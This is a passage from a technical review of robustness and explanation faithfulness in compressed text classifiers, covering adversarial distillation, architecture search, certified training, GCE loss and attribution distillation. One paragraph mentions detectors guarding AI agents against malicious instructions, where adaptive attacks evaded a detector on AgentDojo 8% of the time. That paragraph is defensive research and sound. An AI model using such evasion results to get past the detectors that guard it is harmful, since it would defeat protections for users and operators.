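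Distilling on adversarially altered text probably wouldn't make the student much more robust. Results on the pool don't establish this, because most of its texts were made to fool other models, and such texts usually lower a model's accuracy less than a direct attack does. Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against each student to build the pool, but their published scores don't show how often those attacks succeeded. No other study appears to have directly attacked a fully trained MATE-KD or Combined-KD student.

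Both methods may fail to make the student robust, mainly because they teach it to imitate an ordinary teacher. A student that copied BERT perfectly on every text would be as easy to fool as BERT. A student can be more robust than its teacher, but the MATE-KD loss doesn't reward it for giving the right answer when the teacher misclassifies an altered text.

The altered texts also differ from those an attacker would use. MATE-KD masks words at random, while TextFooler targets the most influential ones. A generator trained to make the teacher and student disagree may favour words that change the meaning, because these often change the teacher's prediction but not the student's. This teaches the student to respond to important words, which helps on HANS, but resisting TextFooler requires it to keep its prediction when a substitution preserves the meaning.

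If the student gains any robustness, Combined-KD's last phase could also undo some of it, because that phase uses only original texts and true labels. In the image experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, even a small weight on true labels reduced the student's robustness.

One argument for these methods is that the generator keeps adapting to the student's current weaknesses, whereas the adversarial texts that Guo, Yang and colleagues gave AdaBERT in 2021 had targeted its teacher. MATE-KD might therefore offer some protection against attacks that choose replacements in a similar way, such as BERT-Attack. These attacks are still a realistic threat, since *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that swaps guided by a masked language model are more readable than those guided by gradients and still succeed. A developer could also fine-tune the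 finished student on texts that fool it, though this would somewhat reduce its accuracy on clean text.

### Altered texts written by large language models

More recent methods use a large language model to write the altered texts. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) prompt a model such as GPT-4o to reverse a text's label with as few changes as possible, for example by changing "loved" to "hated". They check that the teacher's answer also changes, then train the student on both the original and the altered text.

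Each pair helps the student locate the teacher's decision boundary. If the teacher assigns two texts to different classes and the student matches it on both, the student's boundary must also pass between them. In a simple two-class model, how much a text helps to estimate the boundary depends on p(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for one class. This is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so a borderline text can be about 13 times as informative as one the teacher classifies confidently.

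The method helps most when there is very little data. Hamman and colleagues trained one DeBERTa student on eight SST-2 reviews and a second on four reviews plus their altered versions. Clean accuracy was 61.7% for the first and 71.9% for the second. With 512 texts, the advantage disappeared (89.9% and 89.2%). They suggest that the altered texts may reduce reliance on misleading cues, and they prove that the student's decision boundary stays close to the teacher's if each text is close to its altered version and the pairs cover the whole boundary. But a student with nearly the same boundary as its teacher would also share many of its weaknesses. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the approach to question answering and keeps only altered examples that pass a difficulty test based on the teacher.

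*HarmAug* (2024) used prompts written by a language model to distil a safety classifier with 435 million parameters, which performed about as well as models with more than 7 billion. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) instead altered the teacher's training data with misspellings, reordered words and misleading examples written by another model. They then distilled the teacher into a student with 149 million parameters, which also looks up similar labelled examples when classifying a request. Across ten safety benchmarks, the student achieved 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

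*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) shows that a fixed benchmark can miss weaknesses in a detector that protects an AI agent. Before adversarial training, none of the fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, but 8.0% of attacks adapted to the detector did.

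## How much accuracy does robustness cost a small classifier?

In the most direct comparison, from 2021, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of full-size BERT by at most one point but lowered that of its distilled students by 5 to 16 points. A search for better student architectures seemed to gain more robustness while losing less accuracy, but the results were tested only against the attack that guided the search. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that smaller models often lose more accuracy, though most of it concerns models larger than these students.

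### Adversarial fine-tuning of BERT and its students

Guo and colleagues added altered texts to BERT's training data. They also took two student models that were already trained, PKD and AdaBERT, and fine-tuned them on altered texts. The table shows accuracy before and after this defence, with TextFooler as the attack.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Break-even share |
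|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 92.3% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 21.3% | 2% |
| SST-2, PKD | 90.7% → 83.7% | 6.2% → 14.0% | 47% |
| SST-2, AdaBERT | 89.0% → 73.4% | 7.1% → 22.0% | 51% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.0% → 94.0% | 27.0% → 35.8% | 10% |
| AG News, PKD | 94.8% → 90.0% | 18.7% → 19.3% | 89% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of incoming texts that attackers would have to alter before the defence paid for itself. If a defence loses c points of clean accuracy and gains g points under attack, that share is

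q = c / (c + g)

For AdaBERT, the break-even share of altered reviews is 15.6 / (15.6 + 14.9), or 51%, because the defence raises its errors on ordinary reviews from 110 per thousand to 266. BERT gains from the defence even if attackers alter only one review in forty. PKD's result on AG News is worse than AdaBERT's, with 4.8 points of accuracy lost on ordinary text and 0.6 gained on altered text.

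This fits the idea that a small network lacks the capacity to handle both clean and altered texts, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the students. BERT was trained on the altered texts during its normal fine-tuning, whereas the students were trained on them in an extra stage after distillation, using only the true labels. Losing the teacher's guidance may account for part of their fall in accuracy, and Guo and colleagues didn't check this by putting a student through the same stage with unaltered texts. They also note that the strength of adversarial training affects the balance between accuracy and robustness, so a milder version might have reduced the students' accuracy less.

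### Breeding a more robust student

Guo and colleagues concluded that the student's architecture needed to change. Their method, RoSearch, builds each student from an embedding layer, a block of layers repeated three to eight times, and a final classifier. It represents the block as a graph with an input, an output and up to four layers between them, where connections only run forwards. Each layer is one of four types:

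- A convolution processes up to five neighbouring tokens at a time.
- A separable convolution is a cheaper version that can span up to eleven.
- An attention layer can relate tokens at any distance.
- A gated linear unit learns how much of each number to let through.

The search also chooses the width of each layer and whether to add, multiply or join the outputs that feed into it. It then works like selective breeding:

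1. Take the simplest design the rules allow and make random changes to it until there are 100 candidates.
2. Distil a fine-tuned BERT into each candidate.
3. Measure the candidate's clean accuracy, then attack it with TextFooler and measure its accuracy again.
4. Combine both accuracies and the number of parameters into a score.
5. Pick two candidates at random, discard the one with the lower score, and copy the other with a random change, such as a new connection or a different type of layer.
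6. Distil, attack and score the copy, add it to the population, and return to step 5 until the scores stop improving.

To compare the insides of networks with different shapes in step 2, RoSearch trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of each BERT layer and each student block. The student learns to make its probes agree with the corresponding BERT probes, so the two networks' internal vectors don't have to be the same length. It also learns to match BERT's raw scores and its probabilities at a temperature of 2.

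The score in step 4 is

score = clean accuracy + after-attack accuracy − 2 × parameters in millions

with both accuracies in percentage points. Every extra million parameters must therefore raise the two accuracies by a total of two points to be worthwhile. PKD would score 90.7 + 6.2 − 134, or about −37, so the formula strongly favours small networks.

On SST-2, the search produced a student with 24 million parameters that scored 84.1% on ordinary reviews and 45.8% under TextFooler. On AG News, it produced one with 16.9 million parameters that scored 90.3% and 47.8%. Compared with an undefended PKD student, these students score 6.6 and 4.5 points lower on clean text but 39.6 and 29.1 points higher under attack. The break-even shares of attacked inputs are 14% and 13%, far lower than for adversarially fine-tuned students.

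### How far to trust the winner

Guo and colleagues' search rewards students for withstanding TextFooler, so the students it selects may not withstand other attacks. They report no other attack on the selected students. Part of the gain might also be masking, where a student's output probabilities mislead the attack without making the student more robust. Guo and colleagues found no correlation between robustness to direct and to transfer attacks, so they used only direct attacks to guide the search. A transfer test on the selected students could have revealed masking, but they didn't publish one.

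It is also unclear whether the final test used new texts. The published algorithm scores candidates on a validation set, but the description of the experiments mentions only training and test sets. If the search used the test set, the final figures are somewhat too high, although this alone is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 40 points.

The loss in accuracy may have a cause other than robustness. Throughout the search, the candidates' clean accuracy on SST-2 stayed between 80% and 85% while their robustness gradually rose. AdaBERT reached 89.0% with about a quarter of the winner's parameters, so small size doesn't explain the loss either. Perhaps the designs available to RoSearch, or its training method, limited clean accuracy from the start. In that case, better training might recover some of the loss without reducing robustness.

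The SST-2 winner scores lower than undefended AdaBERT on the search's own formula, at 81.9 (84.1 + 45.8 − 48) against 83.3 (89.0 + 7.1 − 12.8). Its extra 17.6 million parameters lower its score by 35.2 points, slightly more than it gains in accuracy. Anyone who prefers the winner must give more weight to robustness, or less to size, than the formula does.

Guo and colleagues also compared the designs that the search had tried on SST-2. Students with more convolutions or gated units tended to be more accurate on clean text but less robust. More attention layers were associated with lower clean accuracy, while a moderate number was associated with higher robustness. Separable convolutions, in moderate numbers, were the only type associated with both higher accuracy and higher robustness. Blocks with more than three layers and between four and eight connections did best under attack.

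These patterns are suggestive at most. The search built later candidates from earlier ones, so the candidates share many features, and a layer type may look helpful only because a successful earlier candidate had it. BERT and PKD use attention in every layer, yet TextFooler easily fools both.

### Newer measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Guo and colleagues' comparison with distilled text classifiers. The closest is a test of a defence called PURE on smaller and larger versions of six models. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, describe how it changes the vectors in a model's last layer. For each text, PURE finds the direction along which the token vectors vary most and removes it:

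X ← X − (X v) vᵀ

where each row of X is one token's vector and v is that direction. Common words tend to dominate it, so removing it should discard little that helps with classification. PURE then recombines the tokens with a form of attention that has no weights to train. The developer fine-tunes the model normally with these steps in place, without any altered texts.

The table shows how many points each model lost on clean SST-2 reviews and gained under TextFooler. The smaller models have 109 to 184 million parameters and the larger ones 331 to 435 million. BGE and GIST are encoders that produce one vector for a whole text, and OPT is a text generator.

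| Model | Smaller, lost | Smaller, gained | Larger, lost | Larger, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.2 | 24.1 | 1.4 | 21.0 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| DeBERTa | 1.3 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 27.9 |
| BGE | 3.7 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 20.5 |
| GIST | 3.8 | 18.4 | 2.4 | 17.1 |
| OPT | 6.0 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 |

The smaller version lost more clean accuracy in four of the six pairs. On average, the smaller models lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy and gained 13.6 points of robustness, while the larger ones lost 1.8 and gained 17.4. The difference is in the same direction as in the 2021 result but much smaller, and even the smallest model here is larger than PKD.

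Wang, Xiao and colleagues also confirm that a full-size BERT can gain some robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Nine of the ten defences they tried on SST-2 lost less than two points. FreeLB lost none and gained 4.4 points under TextFooler, while DNE lost 5.4 points and gained 4.6. PURE gained the most, but part of its advantage may be masking, because it finds the direction v with a randomised calculation that can make the model's outputs vary between queries. When they used an exact calculation on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, accuracy under attack fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the undefended model's 2.3%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82.2% to 75.8%, so the loss of randomness isn't the only possible cause of the drop under attack.

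Adversarial training doesn't always improve robustness, even for BERT. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with altered texts making up 10% of the training data. They tested it after each stage with A2T, a synonym attack that uses gradients. Clean accuracy was 0.3 to 2.3 points lower than with training on unaltered texts. Accuracy under attack was 2.7 points higher for political bias, but 4.0 points lower for hate speech and 1.9 points lower for gender bias. These figures contradict the paper's description of a clear gain in robustness, especially on hate speech.

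Their other experiments show the opposite trade-off, with gains in accuracy and losses in robustness. A developer with only 600 labelled texts might first train on 12,000 texts about a related kind of bias. For gender bias, this extra training raised the clean accuracy of GPT-2, a text generator with 117 million parameters, from 76.3% to 79.1%, but also raised the attack success rate from 39.7% to 47.8%. The 762-million-parameter version gained 0.9 points of accuracy, and its attack success rate barely changed. Across training orders, the extra training made the base versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa easier to fool in 83% to 100% of cases, and the large versions in 50% to 75%.

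Some newer work does include very small models. *DACTYL* (2025) tests detectors of machine-written text, including TinyBERT and a distilled RoBERTa, after training them with a loss that focuses on performance at low false-alarm rates. The difficult test texts came from generators with extra training on a particular kind of writing, and nobody had edited them to fool a detector. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 435 million parameters, was the only detector that improved on both ordinary and difficult texts. The others generally gained on one and lost on the other.

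The clearest measurements of how size affects adversarially trained students come from image classifiers. Takahashi and colleagues used a single robust teacher to train students of four sizes. Shrinking the student from 21 million parameters to 1 million, the smallest size, lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 78.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.5% to 44.3%.

### A dial between accuracy and robustness

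Small classifiers can also train directly for a guarantee. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) limit how fast a network's outputs can change when its input does. For each output i and input number j, they calculate Mᵢⱼ, an upper limit on the slope. If a word swap shifts each input number by δⱼ, output i can't change by more than

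Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

Suppose the limits for two input numbers are 2 and 0.5, and a swap shifts them by 0.1 and 0.4. The output can then change by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the same limit holds for both classes and the correct one leads by 1, the swap can't flip the label. Training minimises

L = (1 − β) · CE + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

so β works as a dial. At zero, training considers only accuracy, and higher values flatten the network's response to every change, including changes that ought to alter the label.

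Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDb, which means that the network classifies 84.3% of reviews correctly whichever of the allowed synonyms an attacker chooses. It also classifies these reviews correctly when they are unaltered, so its clean accuracy is at least 84.3%. DistilBERT scored 92.8% on IMDb without any defence, so the network's clean accuracy is at most about 8.5 points lower if the test reviews are comparable. However, the guarantee covers only the synonyms on the developer's list, and attackers can use others.

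*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how quickly the slopes change. It reports a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a set of Yahoo texts, about 23 points above the earlier method, and calls its clean accuracy competitive. Both methods apply to small recurrent and convolutional networks trained without a teacher. Neither paper tests whether a distilled student could get the same guarantee with a similar loss of accuracy.

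### When is the loss worth accepting?

The answer can depend on how a developer combines the two accuracies. Guo and colleagues add them, and by that measure adversarial fine-tuning made AdaBERT slightly worse, lowering the total from 96.1 to 95.4. Takahashi and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

H = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is clean accuracy and b is accuracy under attack. It stays low if either one is low. By this measure, the same fine-tuning greatly improved AdaBERT, from 13.2 to 33.9. Neither formula takes account of how often attacks happen, so the break-even share is more useful to someone choosing a filter.

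The break-even share still counts every error equally. In a spam filter, only spammers disguise their messages, and losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting one advertisement through. Suppose a filter receives 9,000 genuine messages and 1,000 disguised spam messages. A defence raises the share of genuine messages it blocks from 1% to 5% and lowers the share of spam it misses from 90% to 50%. The filter then stops 400 more spam messages but blocks 360 more genuine ones. Few mail providers would accept that if blocked messages disappeared, but more might if recipients could find them in a folder, or if the spam contained links that steal passwords.

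The gain also depends on how much access attackers have. If they can't query the deployed student, they have to reuse texts built against another model, and those texts fooled the undefended PKD far less often than a direct attack did. The gain from a defence is then much smaller, so the break-even share is likely to be higher than the figures above.

On SST-2, the adversarially trained full-size BERT is 8.0 points more accurate than the RoSearch winner on ordinary reviews but 24.5 points less accurate under attack. A deployer who can run BERT would therefore make fewer errors overall with it unless attackers altered more than about a quarter of the reviews. On a phone that can't hold BERT's 110 million parameters, the RoSearch winner is easier to justify, provided it also withstands attacks other than TextFooler.

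## Can one training objective give both robustness and explanations?

No published experiment appears to show one training objective giving a compressed text classifier both robustness and trustworthy explanations. The most direct attempt, from 2021, made a small network harder to fool with two simple attacks but helped little against a stronger one. That study also tested explanations, but the test doesn't show what the network's predictions depend on. In other experiments, distilled students chose the same labels as their teachers but relied on different words. Adversarial training sometimes made a classifier more robust but its explanations less stable.

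### A small network trained with several losses

In *Adversarially Robust and Explainable Model Compression with On-Device Personalization for Text Classification*, Qiang, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compressed an LSTM from 2 million parameters to 200,000. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state after each word. Each word embedding and hidden state in the small version has 10 numbers instead of 100. Nearly all the savings come from the embeddings, because the recurrent layer has only 80,400 parameters in the large model and 840 in the small one. These counts follow from the formula 4H(d + 1 + H), where d is the length of an embedding and H the length of the hidden state.

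Other on-device classifiers avoid a large embedding table. According to Qiang and colleagues, SGNN (self-governing neural network) hashes text into short codes, while PRADO learns how to make the codes and adds attention and convolutions. FastGRNN is a compact recurrent network originally designed for small connected devices.

Qiang and colleagues train the large model first, then train the small one to minimise

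L = 0.2 · L(task) + 0.8 · [L(embedding) + L(hidden) + L(label)] + 0.5 · L(auto) + 0.5 · L(aspect)

They chose the weights by trial. The terms work as follows:

- **Embedding and hidden state.** An autoencoder, a network that shortens a vector and then rebuilds it, reduces the large model's vectors to 10 numbers. The loss is the mean squared difference between these and the small model's vectors.
- **Autoencoder.** This term penalises errors in the rebuilt vectors. Without it, the shortened vectors and the small model's could all become zero, which would match perfectly but carry no information.
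- **Label.** This is the usual distillation loss, at a temperature of 80. If one of four classes leads the others by 8 in the teacher's raw scores, the softened probabilities are 0.27 for that class and 0.24 for each of the others.
- **Aspect.** This optional term links the hidden state to named topics, such as the food or the service in a restaurant review.
- **Task.** The small model learns from the true labels through Guided Complement Entropy (GCE), which replaces cross-entropy.

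### Spreading probability over the wrong classes

GCE comes from work on images. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, wanted a loss that would make a classifier robust without adversarial examples or a teacher. It raises the probability of the true class and spreads what is left evenly over the wrong ones. For one example with K classes, let p be the probability of the true class and pⱼ that of wrong class j. Then

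qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p)

GCE = p^α · Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ / ln(K − 1)

The sum covers only the wrong classes. It is lowest when they all have the same probability, and dividing by ln(K − 1) keeps the result between −1 and 0. The factor p^α reduces the effect of the sum while the model still gives the true class a low probability. The published formula has a minus sign in front, but minimising that version would favour a low p and uneven probabilities across the wrong classes, the opposite of the stated aim.

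Suppose that a news classifier with four classes gives the true one a probability of 0.7, and that α is 1/3.

| Probabilities of the wrong classes | Cross-entropy | GCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.357 | −0.888 |
| 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.357 | −0.235 |

Cross-entropy gives the two answers the same loss, but GCE gives the first a much lower loss. The true class leads its closest rival by 1.95 in raw score in the first answer but by only 0.92 in the second, so an attacker has a smaller gap to close in the second. A wider gap helps only if the scores don't also become more sensitive to changes in the input.

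With two classes, GCE gives the model nothing to learn from. There is only one wrong class, so q is 1 and ln q is 0 whatever p is. The divisor ln(K − 1) is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Without the divisor, the loss is zero for every prediction, and so is its gradient. A spam filter with two labels would therefore need a different loss. Qiang and colleagues also adapted a two-class sentiment classifier to individual users, but they don't say what replaced GCE there. The results were mixed, and for one user the personalised model scored 69.6%, compared with 75.1% for the shared model.

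The image results suggest that part of GCE's benefit depends on weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, GCE raised accuracy from 14.8% to 41.2% under a single-step attack. Under a 40-step attack with the same limit on pixel changes, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 5.9%, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack only from 0% to 0.8%. When Chen and colleagues combined GCE with adversarial training, accuracy under the 40-step attack was 41.57%, compared with 41.50% for cross-entropy. GCE can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs if α is badly chosen. On CIFAR-100, an α of 1/2 raised the error rate from 31.9% to 40.6%, while 1/3 left it almost unchanged. Qiang and colleagues don't give their α, and they cite an unrelated paper for GCE.

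### Results on news and reviews

Qiang and colleagues used three attacks. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, the gradient attack uses the model's gradients to find influential words and modifies them, and the letter-swap attack swaps two neighbouring letters in the most important words. The table shows the small model's accuracy with and without the teacher, and with each of the two task losses.

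| Data and training | Clean | PWWS | Gradient | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, no teacher, cross-entropy | 89.5% | 52.4% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
| AG News, no teacher, GCE | 90.5% | 56.7% | 89.3% | 74.4% |
| AG News, teacher, cross-entropy | 91.0% | 55.4% | 89.6% | 70.3% |
| AG News, teacher, GCE | 91.1% | 58.2% | 90.2% | 79.6% |
| Yelp, no teacher, cross-entropy | 61.0% | 36.4% | 43.7% | 42.4% |
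| Yelp, no teacher, GCE | 59.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 43.7% |
| Yelp, teacher, cross-entropy | 62.7% | 36.6% | 56.4% | 43.8% |
| Yelp, teacher, GCE | 61.6% | 35.4% | 62.5% | 45.3% |

On AG News, the full scheme raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and accuracy under letter swaps by 11.4. GCE alone accounts for 6.2 of those 11.4 points and the teacher alone for 2.1. The scheme didn't lower clean accuracy on any of the four datasets, whereas adversarial fine-tuning lowered it substantially for BERT's students.

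The gains were much smaller under PWWS, the strongest of the three attacks in every comparison. Across the four datasets, replacing cross-entropy with GCE in the full scheme raised accuracy by an average of 6 points under each of the other two attacks but only 0.6 under PWWS. On Yelp, GCE slightly lowered accuracy under PWWS, and the full scheme did a point worse than ordinary training.

PRADO, with 175,000 parameters, was 0.8 to 3 points more accurate than the compressed LSTM on clean text. Qiang and colleagues took PRADO's results from an earlier paper and couldn't attack it because its code wasn't available. They attacked FastGRNN, but it scored only 26.7% on clean Yelp reviews, where a simple classifier based on weighted word counts scored 59.9%. Their FastGRNN model had probably not learned the task, so beating it is weak evidence for the compressed LSTM.

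### Removing a loss or changing the size

Qiang and colleagues removed the parts of the teacher's guidance one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy under letter swaps.

| Loss removed | Yelp | Yahoo | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 60.3%, 37.4% | 70.0%, 45.2% | 89.8%, 68.5% |
| Hidden state | 60.7%, 38.6% | 70.4%, 45.3% | 90.0%, 69.6% |
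| Label | 61.0%, 36.8% | 70.9%, 44.8% | 90.4%, 75.7% |
| None | 61.6%, 45.3% | 71.5%, 49.6% | 91.1%, 79.6% |

They conclude that a loss matters more the closer it is to the network's output. Their results on clean text show the reverse, since removing the embedding loss did the most harm on all three datasets and removing the label loss did the least. Under letter swaps, the label loss had the largest effect on Yelp and Yahoo but the smallest on AG News.

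These results are odd in two other ways. First, in eight of the nine cases, removing one loss left the model less robust to letter swaps than training with GCE and no teacher. On Yelp, for example, the partial schemes scored 37% to 39%, while the model without a teacher scored 43.7%. Second, the label loss has a surprisingly large effect. As printed, it lacks the factor T² that Hinton and colleagues used to keep the teacher's influence steady. At a temperature of 80, that omission would weaken the teacher's influence by a factor of roughly 6,400, yet removing the loss lowered the Yelp score under letter swaps by 8.5 points. Either the code differs from the formula or much of the variation comes from training noise, which Qiang and colleagues don't report.

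They also tried embeddings and hidden states of 5 and 20 numbers.

| Parameters | Yelp | Yahoo | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 53.7%, 37.2% | 50.1%, 35.8% | 90.3%, 68.1% |
| 200,000 | 61.6%, 45.3% | 71.5%, 49.6% | 91.1%, 79.6% |
| 400,000 | 61.8%, 47.3% | 72.2%, 51.9% | 90.7%, 79.9% |

On AG News, halving the 200,000-parameter model lowered clean accuracy by less than a point but lowered accuracy under letter swaps by 11.5 points. On Yahoo, clean accuracy fell more than accuracy under attack, so the smaller model was mainly a worse classifier in general.

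### Problems in the published figures

On Yelp, the compressed model scored 62.5% under the gradient attack and 61.6% without it. The 400,000-parameter version scored 65.9% with the attack and 61.8% without. A direct attack only tries to overturn correct answers, so it can't raise accuracy. Qiang and colleagues mention testing on thousands of altered texts, so they may have used a different sample of reviews for the attack. With 2,000 reviews, chance would typically shift the score by about one point, which could explain the first difference but hardly the second. In any case, the attack lowered the compressed model's accuracy on AG News by less than a point, so it was too weak to reveal much about robustness.

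The PWWS results look more believable. A separate study, *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022), used PWWS to attack an LSTM trained on AG News and measured 54.5% accuracy, close to the 52.4% for the small LSTM with ordinary training.

The F1 scores on AG News can't be right. A class's F1 score combines recall, the share of the class's texts that the model identifies, with precision, the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. Qiang and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 68.4% and an accuracy of 91.1%. The standard AG News test set has four classes of equal size, so that accuracy implies a macro-F1 of at least about 90%, however the errors are distributed. The clean F1 scores are almost exactly three quarters of the accuracies on AG News and about nine tenths on Yahoo, which has ten classes. Counting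 one class's F1 as zero would produce this pattern, but that explanation is a guess.

The dataset sizes don't match the class counts either. Qiang and colleagues list five classes for both Yelp and Amazon, but their 560,000 and 3.6 million training reviews match the standard two-class versions. The five-class versions have 650,000 and 3 million. GCE would have given no signal with two classes. However, accuracies of about 60% suggest that the models did have five classes and the listed sizes are wrong, since classifiers usually score above 90% on the two-class versions.

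### Does attention to the right topic explain a prediction?

Qiang and colleagues tested explanations on restaurant reviews labelled with aspects such as food, price, service and ambience. The network has a vector aⱼ for each aspect and uses the hidden state h to calculate attention weights αⱼ. It then forms the mixture

hₐ = Σⱼ αⱼ aⱼ

and passes it to the final layers. The aspect loss is the mean squared difference between hₐ and h. To score the explanations, Qiang and colleagues add up each aspect's attention weights over all the words in a review. If the aspect with the highest total matches the labelled one, the review counts as a hit. The hit ratio, the share of reviews that are hits, was 12% higher than for a conventionally trained small model.

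If a review says "The waiter was charming" and its labelled aspect is service, the hit ratio counts a hit when service gets the most attention. A hit shows what the review is about, but not why the model called it favourable. The network could also score a hit by copying the aspect, which is one of its inputs. The final layers receive only a mixture of aspect vectors, so the exact attention weights must also carry information about whether the review is favourable, which the hit ratio doesn't measure. A better test would change the attention weights and check whether the prediction changes.

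The hit ratio measures whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it resembles one a person would give. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and it can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If a classifier calls a review hostile because it mentions a particular restaurant, an explanation that cites the restaurant's name is faithful but might look absurd. An explanation that cites "the service was slow" is plausible but misidentifies what the model used.

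Qiang and colleagues don't report how robust their model is when trained without the aspect loss. Their robustness gains come mainly from the task loss and the teacher, so the experiments don't show whether the training that improves explanations also helps against attacks.

### Do students rely on the same words as their teachers?

Word attributions, a common way to explain a classifier's decision, score each word by how much it affected the output. One way to calculate the scores is to delete words one at a time, as TextFooler does to choose its targets. Using gradients is faster because one calculation covers every word.

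*Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Li and Sun, 2022) compared the attributions of a BERT teacher and its six-layer students. It measured the correlation between the teacher's word scores and each student's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

| Student's training | SST-2, same label | SST-2, word correlation | MNLI, same label | MNLI, word correlation |
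|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 93.7% | 0.312 | 87.9% | 0.158 |
| PKD | 93.7% | 0.316 | 88.7% | 0.171 |
| Gradient matching | 94.3% | 0.497 | 89.5% | 0.356 |
| Gradient matching, with sentence vectors | 94.9% | 0.535 | 89.4% | 0.282 |

Ordinary distillation produced students that nearly always agreed with the teacher on film reviews but gave quite different weights to the words. Matching internal layers, as PKD does, hardly helped. This is a serious problem for anyone who audits the teacher and assumes its explanations also apply to the student. However, Wang, Li and Sun didn't compare the teacher with a second full-size BERT trained from a different random seed. Two such models might also have quite different attributions, so compression may not explain all of the disagreement.

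Their remedy adds a loss on the gradients. For each word, the program calculates the gradient of the top class's probability in both models and scales both gradients to length 1. The loss is the squared distance between them, which equals

2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The student uses the teacher's word embeddings and keeps them fixed, so that the directions are comparable. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished student runs at the same speed. The version with sentence vectors also raised average accuracy over several tasks from 83.1% to 83.7%.

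Wang, Li and Sun don't report any attacks on these students. If the teacher has no defence, gradient matching could even make the student easier to attack, since an attacker who finds influential words in the teacher would have a better idea of which words influence the student.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, distilled attributions with Integrated Gradients, which compares a text with a neutral baseline, here a row of padding tokens. For each number in an embedding, the attribution is

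(x − x′) · (average slope of the output on the straight line from x′ to x)

where x comes from the text and x′ from the baseline. The average matters because a word can have a large effect that levels off. If the output is x(2 − x) and x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, but its slope at the end is zero. Using only the final slope gives an attribution of 0. Averaging over four evenly spaced steps gives 0.75, and more steps bring it closer to 1.

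Wu and colleagues combine these numbers into one score per token and scale each text's scores so that only their relative size matters. They then penalise differences between the student's and teacher's scores for every class, not just the predicted one. A six-layer student trained this way averaged 83.4 on their development tests, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. It gained little on SST-2, perhaps because those reviews are short enough for the student to learn which words are important from the teacher's probabilities.

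To save time, they used a single step in their main experiments, so the method used only the final slope. Using more steps made accuracy fluctuate without clearly improving it. Their main results also measure accuracy rather than agreement between the student's and teacher's attributions, so these results can't show that the student learned the teacher's reasons.

Research outside text classification suggests the same. *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* (Alharbi, Vu and Thai, 2021) found that conventional distillation might not pass on a teacher's explanations. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) reports that student image models agree more with their teachers when they also learn to match the teachers' explanations. In machine translation, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tests attributions by giving them to a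 student and checking whether it reproduces the teacher's translations better. Some methods helped substantially and others didn't, so the choice of attribution method matters.

### Explanations after quantization

No study appears to have compared the word attributions of a small text classifier before and after quantization. The nearest test, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), used image classifiers and found that the effect of 4-bit quantization on explanations depended heavily on the architecture. The explanations came from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. For DenseNet-161, the correlation between explanations before and after quantization was 0.984. For ResNet-18, it was 0.825 at 8 bits and 0.556 at 4. For the compact MobileNet-V2, it was only 0.283 at 4 bits, although a different explanation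 method gave 0.748.

The effects seem milder in large language models, but the explanations are of a different kind. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to explain their own answers. Quantization lowered explanation quality by up to 4.4% and faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Forty-eight participants also rated explanations from quantized models up to 8.5% less coherent and trustworthy.

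In one of the faithfulness tests, a model edits a text to change the label it assigns, then classifies the edited text to check whether the label changed. On AG News, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 35.4% of the time at full precision. Its five quantized versions ranged from 31.2% to 42.0%, so some did better than the original. Even at full precision, the model often failed to predict which edits would change its label.

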